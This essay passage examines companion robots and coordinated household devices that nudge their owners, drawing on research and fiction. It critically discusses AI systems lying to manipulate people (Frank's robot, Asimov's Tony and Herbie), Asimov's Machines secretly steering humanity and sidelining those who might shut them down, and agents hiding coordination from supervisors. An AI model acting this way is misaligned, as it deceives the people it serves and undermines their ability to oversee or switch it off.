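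Coordination could also develop without anyone planning it. Suppose the speaker learns that he listens longer after the robot mentions his family, and the robot learns that he agrees more readily when music is playing. Each adapts to the other's effects on him, much as a single robot can learn which wording gets him to agree. After some months, they might reliably make him wistful and then make a request, although no designer intended this and neither device contained a description of the routine.

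Some of the parts already exist. Smart-home apps let people set up routines in which one command dims the lights and starts the music, though the user writes the plan. Song and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google offer tools for building systems of several cooperating agents, and that researchers have built an interface for consulting several voice assistants at once. ElliQ has what its maker calls a "relationship orchestrator", which draws on several language models to produce one robot's behaviour. According to Oitzman and Demaitre, ElliQ also monitors small changes in sleep, mood and daily activity, and can alert relatives and clinicians. This is a kind of shared profile, though it is shared with people rather than appliances.

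Oitzman and Demaitre asked Dor Skuler, the head of ElliQ's maker, how the robot might interact with other robots in future. He replied that robots will need "a relationship manager of sorts on the software layer", with awareness of what is happening in the home and a sense of etiquette. For example, he said a robot that notices him arguing with his wife should either keep away or recognise a good moment to step in and ask about the dishes.

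Keeping out of the way would be polite. The other response could end a quarrel tactfully, but it requires software that watches a couple argue and judges when they will be receptive. Skuler added that the robots should discuss the goals they are trying to optimise for. If he meant with the people in the house, his relationship manager would be much more open than the widower's planner.

Skuler was describing what he thinks robots will need, not a product people can buy. There seems to be no public evidence of a system that uses several household devices to carry out an undisclosed plan for their owner's good, and for now such systems appear mainly in fiction. AI agents could in principle also hide their cooperation from the people who use or supervise them.

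### Three voices, one source

Even honest devices can mislead someone if he mistakes repetition for confirmation. Suppose the widower thinks the odds that he is eating too little, rather than enough, are 1 to 1. His robot, his speaker and his fridge each advise him to eat more. If a device is twice as likely to give this advice when he is eating too little as when he is eating enough, the first piece of advice raises the odds that he is eating too little to 2 to 1.

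If the next device has its own evidence, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first device's, it doubles the odds again. If it only repeats the first device, it adds nothing, because it would have given the same advice whether or not that advice was right.

| Devices that advise him to eat more | Each has its own evidence | All repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
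| Robot | 2 to 1 (67%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| Robot and speaker | 4 to 1 (80%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |
| Robot, speaker and fridge | 8 to 1 (89%) | 2 to 1 (67%) |

Someone who wrongly believes that the devices are independent will put the chance that they are mistaken at one in nine, when it is really one in three. If two of them share a source and the third has its own, the chance is one in five.

All three devices might rely on the same sensor, which counts how often he opens the fridge. If he has been living on bread and tinned fish from the cupboard, they will all make the same mistake, and their agreement will make it more convincing. Different voices and wording would make it more convincing still, because each device would seem to have reached its own conclusion.

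Song and colleagues point out that this problem is more serious with AI than with people. Each person in a group has at least some separate knowledge, whereas a developer can easily run any number of agents on the same data. The number of agents that hold an opinion is then no evidence that it is true.

One remedy is for the devices to disclose what evidence they share. The robot could tell him that it and the fridge are both relying on the fridge door, and he could answer that he has been eating from the cupboard. Another is to let the devices disagree when their evidence differs. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a single dissenting system made people much more likely to keep their own correct answer. A planner that makes every device support the same request removes that dissent, so its owner faces the kind of unanimity that people found hardest to resist.

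### Agreeing to each device but not to the plan

The widower might have approved every device separately. He wanted music from the speaker, recipes from the fridge and reminders from the robot, and he may be happy with all of them. But that does not mean he endorsed a plan in which the speaker softens his mood so that he will agree to the robot's request. Each company could show him a genuine consent form, but none of the forms would describe what the devices do together.

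Refusing is harder too. When he tells a single robot that he is not hungry, that ends the request. When a planner coordinates several devices, he has turned down only one step of its plan, and the fridge may prompt him again ten minutes later without his realising that it is the same request. The limits that companies set for their own products don't solve this. ElliQ's maker promises in its code of ethics to limit how often the robot starts an interaction each day, but three devices with the same limit could together prompt him three times as often.

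Coordination also helps the user. Three unconnected devices might all remind him about lunch, whereas a planner could make sure that only one did. It could also keep the speaker quiet while he was on the telephone, and stop the robot from reminding him about a pill he had already taken. Few people would want the nuisance of approving each of these arrangements.

A reasonable compromise is to ask the user to approve the plan as a whole, but not each small step. He would need to know which devices act together, what they are steering him to do, what information about him they share and who else benefits. He would also need to be able to refuse all of them at once, so that refusing the robot also counted as refusing the fridge.

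A user can agree to a plan for steering them only if somebody can describe it. When devices from different companies have merely adapted to one another, there may be nothing to describe until a pattern has appeared, and no single company could see it. The user could still agree to limits on the result, such as a maximum number of prompts a day from all the devices in their home combined.

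## Caring machines that steer people in fiction

An author can reveal what a fictional machine intended and what became of the person in its care, while the owner of a real companion robot usually has to guess why it said something. Since at least the 1940s, writers have imagined caring machines that steer people. The most detailed portrait of one at home is *Robot & Frank*, a 2012 film directed by Jake Schreier and written by Christopher D. Ford.

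### A robot that says it will lose its memory

Frank is a retired cat burglar with dementia who lives alone in a small town in New York State. His son Hunter lives several hours away and is exhausted from looking after him, so he brings Frank a robot as an alternative to a care home. Frank says he doesn't want or need one. According to The Society Pages, Hunter has programmed the robot to help his father through healthy eating and mental and physical exercise, so its goals come from Hunter.

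Some of the robot's prompts are plain requests with a reason. When Frank is about to have an unhealthy drink, the robot warns him that it's bad for gout. He objects that he doesn't have gout, and the robot answers, "You do not have gout. Yet." Frank can consider the warning and still have the drink.

The robot also appeals to Frank's sympathy. Early in the film, according to TV Tropes, it tells him that if it fails to care for him, it will go back to the factory to have its mind erased, which it hopes to avoid. Later it admits that it doesn't care about its memories and claimed otherwise only to coerce him into cooperating.

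The admission is easy to miss. TeachWithMovies' *Robot and Frank*, a lesson plan on robot ethics, treats the threat as sincere and has pupils discuss whether a memory wipe would be enough punishment for the robot. It even calls the robot "not deceptive at all". KQED's *Stealing Time At Life's Climax In 'Robot & Frank'*, an NPR review, is more accurate because it lists guilt among the robot's tools.

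The robot takes back only its claim that it minds being erased. Its admission leaves open whether the factory really erases robots that fail. As with the widower's sad robot, the feeling is false, but this appeal is stronger because it makes Frank responsible for something like a death. It also concerns memory, which he is losing himself. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, "manipulate" fits better than "coerce", since Frank can still eat what he likes. The robot uses a false belief to play on his sympathy and gives him no reason of his own to eat well.

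### What the lie achieves and what it costs

It is hard to say how much the lie achieves, because Frank soon finds a better reason to cooperate. The robot wants him to have a project and suggests gardening, which bores him. Then he discovers that the robot can learn to pick locks. Christianity Today's *Robot & Frank* observes that planning burglaries gives his days a focus and greatly improves his health, which is why the robot agrees to take part. At most, the lie keeps him fairly cooperative until he finds a project of his own.

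The burglaries also show how narrow the robot's goal is. It pursues Frank's health, and a jewel theft serves that goal at least as well as a vegetable patch. A friend who cared about him more broadly might enjoy his high spirits but still worry about prison. When Hunter asked for mental exercise, he presumably didn't think he needed to rule out crime.

Frank approves of the robot more as their friendship grows. His daughter Madison, who campaigns against robots, moves in to look after him and switches it off. She cooks badly and can't keep the house in order, and Frank makes messes on purpose and complains about her care until she turns the robot back on. He reluctantly admits that it is his friend. By then he plainly wants it there, but like Kim Choong-ki with his Hyodol doll, he approves only after he has become attached. Frank also manipulates his daughter to get his way, so the person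 in care may be good at steering others too.

The lie causes trouble when Frank becomes the main suspect in a large jewel theft. The robot's memory could serve as evidence against him, so he ought to erase it, but he refuses. The robot has to argue that it is not a person and that a wipe would do it no harm. It had encouraged the opposite belief for the sake of his diet, and that belief could now send him to prison.

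The lie is probably not the only cause of his reluctance. Raz Greenberg, reviewing the film for Strange Horizons, suggests that Frank has learned how precious memory is by losing his own, and writes that he cannot bring himself to end even an artificial memory. Frank does eventually press the reset button. TeachWithMovies describes his sadness at having to do so, and TV Tropes notes that the robot looks as if it is dying. Frank had come to care about the robot, and its earlier confession that it didn't care about itself did not spare him grief.

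Schreier and Ford treat the robot's lie leniently. Frank still trusts the robot after he learns that it lied, unlike most people in the experiments on robot deception. His trust is believable because the robot confesses of its own accord and he already values it as an accomplice. The film's last scene is less comforting, because Frank is living in a care home, which the robot was supposed to make unnecessary, and the other residents have identical robots.

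Critics disagree about how happy the story is. The Society Pages' reviewers find Frank's relationship with the robot more giving and mutual than his relationship with his children, and think the film depicts care "in a deeply human way". Greenberg finds something both funny and sad in it, and thinks the robot is a perfect replacement for human company because it never questions Frank's dreams of his glorious criminal past. Both readings fit the film, but Greenberg identifies a danger that is easy to miss because the robot succeeds. Hunter wanted the robot to make his father behave like a sensible retired man, but it went along with almost anything that kept Frank well.

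### A staged embrace

In Isaac Asimov's "Satisfaction Guaranteed" (1951), collected in *The Complete Robot*, Claire Belmont ends up with a broken heart that a better use of one evening might have prevented. A company tests a handsome housekeeping robot, Tony, in her home while her husband Larry is away for three weeks. Claire knows about the test and that the company wants to persuade ordinary people to accept robots. She tells Tony that Larry thinks she has no brain and wants her to be an elegant hostess like Gladys Claffern.

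At first Tony helps Claire openly. He reads library books on decoration, cosmetics and fashion, cuts her hair, and sends her shopping at the company's expense. Then she invites Gladys and her friends to see the house. Tony opens the curtains, and as the guests arrive he takes Claire in his arms and tells her he does not want to leave. The guests see the embrace and conclude that mousy Claire has a magnificent lover. According to TV Tropes, her terror at the party turns into the aloofness of an experienced socialite.

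Susan Calvin, the company's psychologist, later explains that Tony was obeying the First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. Tony counted Claire's low opinion of herself as harm and staged the scene to cure it. But Claire has fallen in love with him, and the company will have to change the design.

Tony needed to fool only the guests. He could have told Claire his plan and asked her to play along, and Gladys would have been just as envious. Claire would quite likely have agreed to that, but she would have been very unlikely to agree to a false declaration of love. Tony also accepted without question that she should become the wife Larry's career required. That assumption reflects the story's time, but a machine that tries to raise someone's confidence may still make the same mistake and help her meet a standard she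 would be better off rejecting.

Asimov had already found another weakness in the First Law. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot named Herbie can read minds, so he knows when an answer would hurt. He tells people what they want to hear, and he falsely tells one ambitious scientist that his director has resigned. Herbie breaks down when Calvin confronts him with a question that will hurt someone whether or not he answers it. Chatbots that learn to flatter from users' ratings have a similar fault, but theirs comes from training rather than from a rule against causing pain.

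### Planners that nobody sees

Frank's robot works alone. When he and the town librarian ask their two robots to talk to each other, the librarian's robot says it has no task that requires conversation with the other. Asimov imagined machines that work together in "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in *I, Robot* (1950). Computers called the Machines guide the economies of the world's four regions, and small things have begun to go wrong. There is too much steel, a Mexican canal is two months late, and production has fallen at the Almaden mercury mines.

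Stephen Byerley, the world's chief coordinator, finds that people involved in these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. He assumes they have been ignoring the Machines' advice, and he plans to outlaw the society. Calvin thinks the Machines themselves caused the failures.

She first explains how the Machine handles disobedience. If an executive tends to depart from his instructions, the Machine learns by how much and in what direction, and adjusts the next instruction to compensate. In an invented example, a manager always makes a tenth more steel than he is told to. If the world needs 1,100 tons, the Machine tells him to make 1,000. He then makes the 1,100 tons needed, believing that he has defied the Machine.

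According to Calvin, the Machines also use small failures to remove their opponents from important posts, while hurting them as little as possible. A factory owner loses his plant and gets a lesser job elsewhere. The Machines do this because they must protect humanity as a whole and judge that their own destruction would harm it most. ElliQ's maker also wants its robot to stay plugged in, but the Machines act against people who might shut them down.

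The people the Machines steer do not know it. When asked about the errors, a Machine replied only that "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that the truth would hurt people's pride and make them unhappy. The secrecy harmed Villafranca, the canal's engineer, who insisted that the Machine had given him a different answer the first time. If Calvin is right, he was probably telling the truth, but his superiors assumed that he was covering up his own mistake, and he resigned.

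Byerley calls this horrible, and Calvin replies that it may be wonderful, because it will end war. She argues that humanity never controlled its future, since it was always at the mercy of the climate, the economy and war. But people who understand droughts can prepare for them, while the Machines conceal their plans and have already allowed for whatever their opponents will do. People also can't test Calvin's theory, because a real blunder by a Machine would look exactly like a correction too subtle for them to follow.

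Naomi Kritzer's "Cat Pictures Please" (2015) is a comedy about a similar secret. Its narrator is a search engine that has become conscious, loves cat pictures and wants to help the people who post them. According to Writing Atlas' *Cat Pictures Please*, it knows everything about its users, including their home addresses and their taste in pornography. It steers them mainly by choosing what they see online.

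Spicer's *The AI Computer as Therapist* recounts how a fictional AI tries to help three people, with mixed results. Stacy is depressed and hates her job. The AI makes sure she comes across job openings and the idea of therapy, and she eventually sees a therapist and finds work she loves. Bob is a conservative pastor who preaches against gay marriage and secretly looks at advertisements from men seeking men. The AI tries to steer him towards men who might know him, and one of them persuades him to come out to his wife. He moves to Iowa, works at a liberal church and finds a boyfriend. Bethany cannot pay her bills, and she baffles the AI by raising money from strangers and spending it on shoes that hurt her feet.

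None of the three knows about the AI or has given it permission. Stacy would probably be grateful if she found out. Bob is happier too, but the AI risked his marriage and his livelihood. Kritzer has him meet a considerate man, but a less considerate one could have exposed him to his whole congregation.

Spicer objects to the AI's certainty that it knows how people ought to live. He cites the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who warned his colleagues against wanting a patient's good too much, and wonders whether the AI is like a bad therapist. The comparison fits how the AI treats Bob better than how it treats Stacy. A depressed person like Stacy may need someone else to make the first move, and she is free to ignore a vacancy the AI shows her.

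Kritzer's narrator admires an earlier story, Bruce Sterling's "Maneki Neko" (1998), because everyone in it does what the AI tells them. Machines in Tokyo run a network of favours. A man's handheld device tells him to buy two coffees and give the second to a stranger who looks down on his luck, and he never thinks to ask why. The network also torments Louise, an American prosecutor who has shut part of it down. She sits on chewing gum, her letters go missing and her toilets won't flush, but she can prove nothing in court. A person who runs one small errand for the network cannot tell whether it is meant to help someone or punish them.

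### Machines that announce their purpose

Telling people about the steering would spare Louise from having to prove it, but it doesn't help much if they cannot refuse. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), sleek black robots called humanoids open a shop in the small town of Two Rivers. The motto on the window is "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They offer their services free and soon replace the town's police officers and bank tellers. They also ruin Underhill, who sells cruder machines.

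The humanoids in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" sincerely try to protect people from harm, as advertised. Because almost anything can cause harm, they take away tools and forbid sports and every other risky activity, leaving people with nothing to do. This is hard paternalism, imposed by force rather than manipulation. People who remain unhappy receive drugs or brain surgery. Sledge, the scientist who invented the humanoids to end war, tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no memory of inventing them.

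Underhill then tells his humanoid that he is perfectly happy, because he fears it will operate on him too. His answer is no evidence that he is happy, though a survey would count it as a success. Having ElliQ question its own users raises a milder version of the same problem.

Galaxy Press reads the folded hands in the title of "With Folded Hands" as a sign of submission, but they are also idle. Few people would object to a humanoid that caught them when they fell off a ladder, and many frail people would welcome one. The trouble begins when the humanoid takes the ladder away. Its only instruction about a person's good is to prevent harm, so it doesn't consider that mending one's own roof might be worth the risk of a bruise.

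In *Better Living Through Algorithms* (2023), Kritzer imagines an app, Abelique, that people can easily ignore. Linnea, an office worker, installs it because her boss insists. She pretends her goals are about productivity, but the app clears her answers and urges her to use it for her own benefit. She admits that she once wanted to learn to draw. The next morning a volunteer calls to wake her and tells her to open the curtains, and the app has her draw a dragon before work, telling her the picture doesn't have to be good.

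Abelique mostly steers people with plain requests, many delivered by other users. After two weeks, Linnea makes wake-up calls herself. The app sends her home from work on time, buys a sketchbook with the money she saves by taking the bus, and introduces her to other artists in parks and cafés. ElliQ suggests calling a relative, whereas Abelique delivers the reminder itself through a call from another person.

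Linnea knows that the app is steering her, but for months she doesn't know who runs it. Her friend Margo, a journalist, discovers that computer scientists at a university gave an AI the goal of making people happier and watched what happened. A former student defends the project by saying that it compared only good things with one another. Linnea had agreed to share a lot of information about herself, even a video of her wardrobe, but not to take part in an experiment. The app loses some of its magic for her when she learns how it works.

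Then marketers fill the app with spam, and Linnea uses it less and less. Abelique asks less of her in turn, which is the opposite of what companion apps do when a user says goodbye. She stops drawing until another artist messages her to suggest they meet. Linnea asks the artist whether the app told her to write. It didn't, and the two go painting in the park.

Kritzer gives the app the best result such a product could have, since Linnea keeps the hobby and the company after she stops using it. But her question is also sad, because months of well-meant prompting have made her wonder whether a friendly message is really from a friend.

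Readers have drawn opposite lessons from the story. In a review on the book site Bookrastinating, enne enjoyed reading about technology that seems to have people's interests at heart, when most technology exploits them. Literature Frenzy's *Better Living Through Algorithms by Naomi Kritzer* (2025) opens with "Skynet is just around the corner", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and reads the story as being about AI's rapid encroachment on private life. The wardrobe video supports that reading, but the plot fits enne's better because people with something to sell spoil the app.

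### Advice that is never wrong

"The Whispering Earring", a very short story that the blogger Scott Alexander posted in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), is about an earring with no commercial interests, no secret aims and no power to compel anyone. It first tells every wearer, "Better for you if you take me off." If they ignore this, it never repeats it, and from then on it advises them on their decisions. It always recommends what would make them happiest, and it is always right.

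The earring's advice begins with major decisions and extends to bedtimes and breakfast. Eventually it whispers in a language of hisses and clicks that correspond to single muscle movements, and the wearer follows them by reflex. Most wearers end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. The histories of 274 wearers include no one who regretted the advice. But priests who prepare the bodies for burial find that the parts of the brain used for deliberate thought have wasted away. A sage questions the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

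A designer who subtracted points for regret would subtract nothing from the earring's score. If people do lose something by wearing it, the designer can't detect this by measuring regret, because people who can no longer think things over can't regret the loss.

Readers argued about whether the loss matters. One commenter asked why it matters who lives such a successful life, so long as somebody does. Alexander asked in reply whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and lived much the same life, only better. Another reader thought the atrophied brains made the earring too obviously sinister. He imagined glasses that make salad taste amazing and dishonest salesmen look dishonest, with a knob that the wearer can turn up or down. The wearer still seems to make every decision, so it is much harder to say what he has given up.

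A 2026 essay, *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"*, defends the earring because it begins by warning people, apparently doesn't lie although it could, and serves the wearer's own aims. If the wearer's character, loves and memories survive after his brain has withered, they must now be in the earring. The author therefore compares it to an artificial limb for the mind, and asks why gaining a better working part should count as a death. He takes stimulants for attention deficit disorder and considers himself the same person on them, with fewer obstacles to doing what he already wanted.

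The comparison with medicine works for the early stages, when the earring helps people do what they have chosen, but it is weaker for the later ones. One reader of *Contra The Usual Interpretation* objected that the earring makes better decisions than its wearer would have made, though they serve the same goals. Achieving a person's goals better than he could does not make something a copy of him. The story also shows only that wearers' lives go well, not whether they keep their characters.

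The warning is less generous than the essay suggests. "Better for you if you take me off" is true, but it gives no reason. Someone who keeps the earring on does not know that his brain will waste away, so he has not given informed approval. In its later advice, too, the earring volunteers only conclusions, though it can evidently answer questions, since the sage asks it many. It never deceives anyone, but it never gives the reasons that make a plain request respectful.

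There may be a better way to use the earring. One early commenter proposed wearing it for a day or two each week, and taking it off for a month if it ever suggested something he could see no plausible reason for. Another asked whether it made people better at deciding, which would make it a learning aid. In *Sadly, The Whispering Earring*, a discussion of using the chatbot Claude to plan one's life, a reader doubted that help must turn into control, since a good earring would protect the wearer's sense of self if he asked it to. Another reader had used Claude as a coach since 2025, and reported losing about 10% of his weight and halving his time on his phone. He still had to decide whether to follow the advice, which could be wrong.

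### The author has already decided who is right

Alexander can write that the earring is never wrong, and nobody in the story can dispute it. Kritzer can make every recipe Abelique recommends delicious. Asimov's characters first agree that the Machines cannot err, then discuss whether to obey them. In *Robot & Frank*, the robot itself repeatedly confirms how much Frank has improved, and the audience has little reason to doubt it.

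Gloomy stories about caring machines are no better as evidence than cheerful ones, because the author decides how people fare. Williamson made people miserable under the humanoids' care, but he could as easily have made them happy. Stories can help readers consider whether steering someone is still wrong when the machine is right about what is good for them, since an author can simply stipulate that it is right. They cannot show how often a real machine would be right, or how its maker would find out when it was wrong.

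Film adds a further difficulty, because viewers who find a machine's warmth convincing are responding to human actors. Robohub's *A Frank Review of the Movie Robot & Frank* points out that Rachael Ma played Frank's robot in a costume and moved her head with empathy during the conversations. Peter Sarsgaard provided the voice.

The widower's story also assumed that the company knew what was good for him. A real company would have to find out what was good for each customer, including those with good reasons not to call a sister.

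## The case for and against robots that nudge their owners

Even a company that knew what was good for its customers would have to decide how hard its robots may push them towards it. Borenstein and Arkin, an ethicist and a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, discuss this in "Robotic Nudges" and also ask whether a companion robot may steer its owner for the sake of other people. They acknowledge that they raise more questions than they answer, but their article and its sequel set out the choices a designer faces.

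### For the owner's own good

The argument for letting robots nudge their owners begins with the fact that people forget things, get distracted and take foolish risks. Many employees don't join a pension scheme even when their employer would pay into it at no cost to them. Devices already beep to warn people of danger, and a robot that reminds its owner about a forgotten pill seems to do much the same. Borenstein and Arkin find wide agreement that nudging is acceptable for children and for people with diminished capacity. But many owners of companion robots are competent adults, and steering them is harder to justify.

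They report two kinds of objection. One is that steering rational adults fails to respect them, however kind the motive. The other is that people will misuse any technique that works, as marketers and political campaigns already do. The widower's control over his robot partly answers the objection about respect, since he can tell it to stop. It protects him less against misuse, because he may not notice when a software update changes what the robot steers him towards.

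Borenstein and Arkin also compare robots with drugs and other biomedical methods of improving people's character. They suggest that a robot could be less invasive because its owner can switch it off. But a habit the owner has learned from the robot may last long after that.

### Praise and disappointment

Borenstein and Arkin call a robot's nudge positive if it relies on rewards or kind words, and negative if it relies on words or mannerisms that show disappointment. In one of their examples, a robot detects smoke and keeps asking its owner not to smoke in the room. This might help him quit smoking, but it might also make him so angry that he avoids the robot, which then can't help him with anything.

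Praise is less safe than it looks, because someone used to hearing "well done" will notice when it doesn't come. Either kind of nudge can also mislead. Borenstein and Arkin warn in *Nudging for Good* that people may think a robot is happy if it smiles when they give to charity.

A designer could avoid both by having the robot state facts, such as how much electricity the household has used. But the sequel cites the psychologists Ham and Midden, who argue that social feedback from a robot changes behaviour more than factual feedback does. If they are right, the factual approach, which leaves the most to the owner's judgement, also influences him least, and a company that measures only results will tend to drop it.

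### The child in front of the television

In one example from "Robotic Nudges", a parent is busy with work while a child sits alone watching television for a long time, and a robot taps the parent to draw attention to the child. This might spare the child some loneliness, but the parent might be startled or take offence at being thought a bad parent. Borenstein and Arkin also doubt whether robots should touch people at all, since a tap could seem threatening or cause an injury.

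When a robot taps a parent to prompt them to pay attention to their child, the usual defences of paternalism don't apply, because the tap is for the child's benefit, not the parent's. It can be defended on the grounds that the parent already owes the child some attention and a small child may not know how to ask for it. But the robot could instead mention how long the child has been alone. That would give the parent the same reason to act, and the parent could reply with something the robot could not have foreseen, for example that the child is watching a film they had begged all week to see.

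In the sequel, Borenstein and Arkin consider nudges that benefit strangers rather than the owner's child. A robot might suggest a heart charity to someone whose relatives have had heart disease, look at him with "sad eyes" if he gives nothing, and look happier when he donates. They add that he is more likely to give if the robot can detect a "vulnerable moment" in which to ask. They seem to mean a receptive moment, but their description is uncomfortably close to the widower's five o'clock request.

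Borenstein and Arkin offer ten questions for judging such nudges. These include whether the person is aware of the nudge, whether it engages rational thinking, whether he can control or avoid it, and whether he would see the result as a benefit. Others concern who mainly benefits, whether refusing has bad consequences, whether the nudge could form a habit or an addiction, and whether the person is especially easy to manipulate. Borenstein and Arkin take the risk of habit seriously even for good deeds, since someone might give away so much that he couldn't pay his own bills.

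The ten questions are useful, but they have no weights or pass mark, and they omit whether the owner already owes what the robot is nudging them to give. The tap and the sad eyes are both obvious to the owner, and both mainly benefit someone else. The tap is easier to defend because the child has a claim on this particular parent, while no single charity has such a claim on the donor.

### Opt in, opt out and no way out

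Borenstein and Arkin describe three designs that give the owner different amounts of control.

With an "opt in" robot, the owner chooses which nudges to receive. Someone who would like reminders to volunteer or give to charity, for example, turns that setting on. This design shows the most respect for the owner's autonomy, and it makes commercial sense because people tend to reject devices they feel they can't control. Its weakness is that the people who would benefit most, such as those who forget to eat, may never turn the nudges on.

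An "opt out" robot nudges from the start until its owner tells it to stop. Most people keep the default setting, so many more owners would be nudged than if they had to opt in. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) cites American pension plans in which automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees from 49% to 86%.

The same figure can be used to argue against nudging. About 37 of every 100 new employees were saving because of a setting somebody else chose. Most were probably glad of the money later, but it is much less clear that owners would be glad to discover that their robot had been asking them for donations by default. Borenstein and Arkin quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning about "subordination to the technology", in which users feel that a device controls them.

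The owner of a "no way out" robot can't turn off nudges that serve social justice, and can avoid them only by not buying or using the robot. Borenstein and Arkin compare it with speed limiters in some cars and with mobile phones whose owners can't stop the police from locating them. The justification is that the good of society outweighs the owner's freedom. They think someone could even argue that a robot should warn the authorities if it can reliably predict certain antisocial acts, though critics would object on grounds of liberty and privacy.

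The speed limiter is a weak precedent. It prevents serious injuries to other people, and drivers broadly agree on what counts as too fast, whereas people disagree about how generous everyone should be. Borenstein and Arkin ask who would have the authority to choose the causes. Opting out is also harder than it sounds. Relatives and welfare offices often provide companion robots, so the person who lives with one may never have decided to buy it, and she may be fond of it by the time she wants to stop using it. Borenstein and Arkin do say that governments should not coerce citizens into using such robots.

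A maker could set different defaults for different kinds of nudges. It could reasonably leave medicine reminders on from the start, if the robot explained them on the first day, and keep appeals on behalf of other people off until the owner asked for them.

### Training a capacity instead of prompting an act

Borenstein and Arkin use the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice to illustrate what a robot might promote. The theory permits inequalities only if they benefit everyone, and the worst off in particular. In a playroom, their robot would smile when children share toys, look disappointed when a child refuses, and encourage children to play with those they don't know well.

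Klincewicz (2019), in *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice*, replies that a dislike of inequality and cliques is not distinctively Rawlsian, since many other moral theories share it. He also sees no clear reason why a robot should encourage charity in particular. He cites the psychologist Paul Bloom's argument that empathy makes people care too much about those they easily identify with and too little about everyone else. A robot that made its owner more empathetic could therefore make that person more partial.

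Klincewicz proposes that robots exercise the mental capacities behind beliefs and good deeds, such as the ability to take another person's point of view, rather than target particular beliefs or deeds. He borrows the exercises from the Stoics of ancient Greece and Rome. The robot could ask its owners how much control they have over something upsetting in the news, or prompt them to review their day before bed. It could also ask them to imagine that a favourite cup had broken, so that they would appreciate it more and cling to it less.

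Such nudges could go badly. The Stoic Epictetus recommended the cup exercise for one's wife and children too, and Klincewicz expects no good to come of a robot asking a happily married father, "what if your wife and children were dead?" Designers would have to decide which subjects the robot must avoid, perhaps with a psychologist's help.

With the working parent, a Stoic robot might say nothing in the afternoon and ask in the evening how the day had gone. The parent might then think of the child unprompted and decide to stop earlier the next day. Any change would come from the parent's own reasons, which is an advantage over the tap. However, the child would still have spent that afternoon alone.

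The proposal is also not morally neutral. The Stoics measured progress by how far a person's concern extends beyond himself, through family and neighbours to the whole human race, and somebody has to decide that wider concern is better. The evidence that the proposal would work is thin. Klincewicz's argument is indirect because it relies on cognitive behavioural therapy, which works and draws on Stoic ideas, and he accepts that only experiments could show whether a robot's version would work. An ordinary computer program could deliver all his exercises. He prefers a robot because its smiles and nods engage people emotionally, but this appeal to emotion brings back the kind of influence that the exercises seemed to avoid.

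### Whether a disclosed nudge still works

Defenders of nudging often argue that it is acceptable so long as people can notice the influence, see its purpose and resist it. Calboli, in *Robot nudgers. What About Transparency?*, points out that some nudges meet this condition easily. A cooling-off period after a purchase is obvious, and it encourages people to think. A default is harder to resist, because even someone who notices it can hardly tell how much it has influenced her.

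Robots complicate matters because they can adjust both how they nudge each person and how much they reveal. They can also act without speaking, for instance by rearranging the pantry. According to Calboli, the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno says that social robots could change people's behaviour by influencing their overall mental and emotional state. This influence would be very difficult to disclose. A robot can easily explain why the soup is at the front of the shelf, but it can't give the same kind of notice when a year of pleasant company has made its owner more trusting.

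Calboli's hardest case is an obese woman who wants a robot to help save her life. She believes she will fail if she knows how it is steering her, so she asks it to hide its nudges completely and irrevocably. He compares this with John Stuart Mill's discussion of people who sell themselves into slavery. The case is hard mostly because her request is irrevocable. If she could end the arrangement whenever she liked, she could stay ignorant of the details without giving up control of her life.

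She may also be wrong that disclosure would ruin the nudge, at least for defaults. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatments they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default answer, and the researchers told people about it either before or after they filled in the form, then let them revise their choices. The default still influenced them. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues set a default donation to climate protection. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. None of these disclosures significantly weakened the default's effect.

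Defenders of nudging can fairly conclude that defaults don't depend on secrecy. But if people behave the same way after a warning, it hasn't given them much more control. Defaults may be a special case, because they work partly through inertia. In the DISARM experiment, by contrast, labels greatly reduced the effect of a chatbot's manipulative phrases. A companion's emotional appeals are more like that chatbot's tactics than like a pre-ticked box, so disclosure would probably weaken them a good deal.

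Calboli also considers a robot that learns which mixture of nudging and disclosure steers its owner most effectively. The robot could use what it learns to teach her to arrange her own surroundings, so that she needs its help less. He worries that close monitoring would provoke reactance, the urge to resist when one's freedom seems under threat. A robot that learned only from whether its owner complied might also learn to explain itself when she isn't listening. Designers should therefore set the disclosure rules in advance and not let the robot change them.

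### How strong nudges are

Defenders sometimes say that nudges are too mild to threaten anyone's freedom, and there is some evidence for this. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person past about 67% of those who received no nudge. The researchers warned, however, that journals had disproportionately published studies in which nudges worked.

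Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this bias in *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*. They estimated the average effect of nudges at 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. An effect of that size would move the typical person past only about 52% of people who weren't nudged. They added that results varied so much between studies that some nudges may well work.

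*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided much of the publication bias in nudge research by using the full records of two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, the nudges raised the share who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average increase was 8.7 points.

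The average effect of a nudge seems to be small, though a strong default can still have a large effect. This is a problem for defenders of nudging, because nudges too weak to threaten anyone's freedom may also be too weak to do much good. For example, a reminder given five times a day that each time raised the chance of drinking a glass of water by 1.4 percentage points would add about 26 glasses a year.

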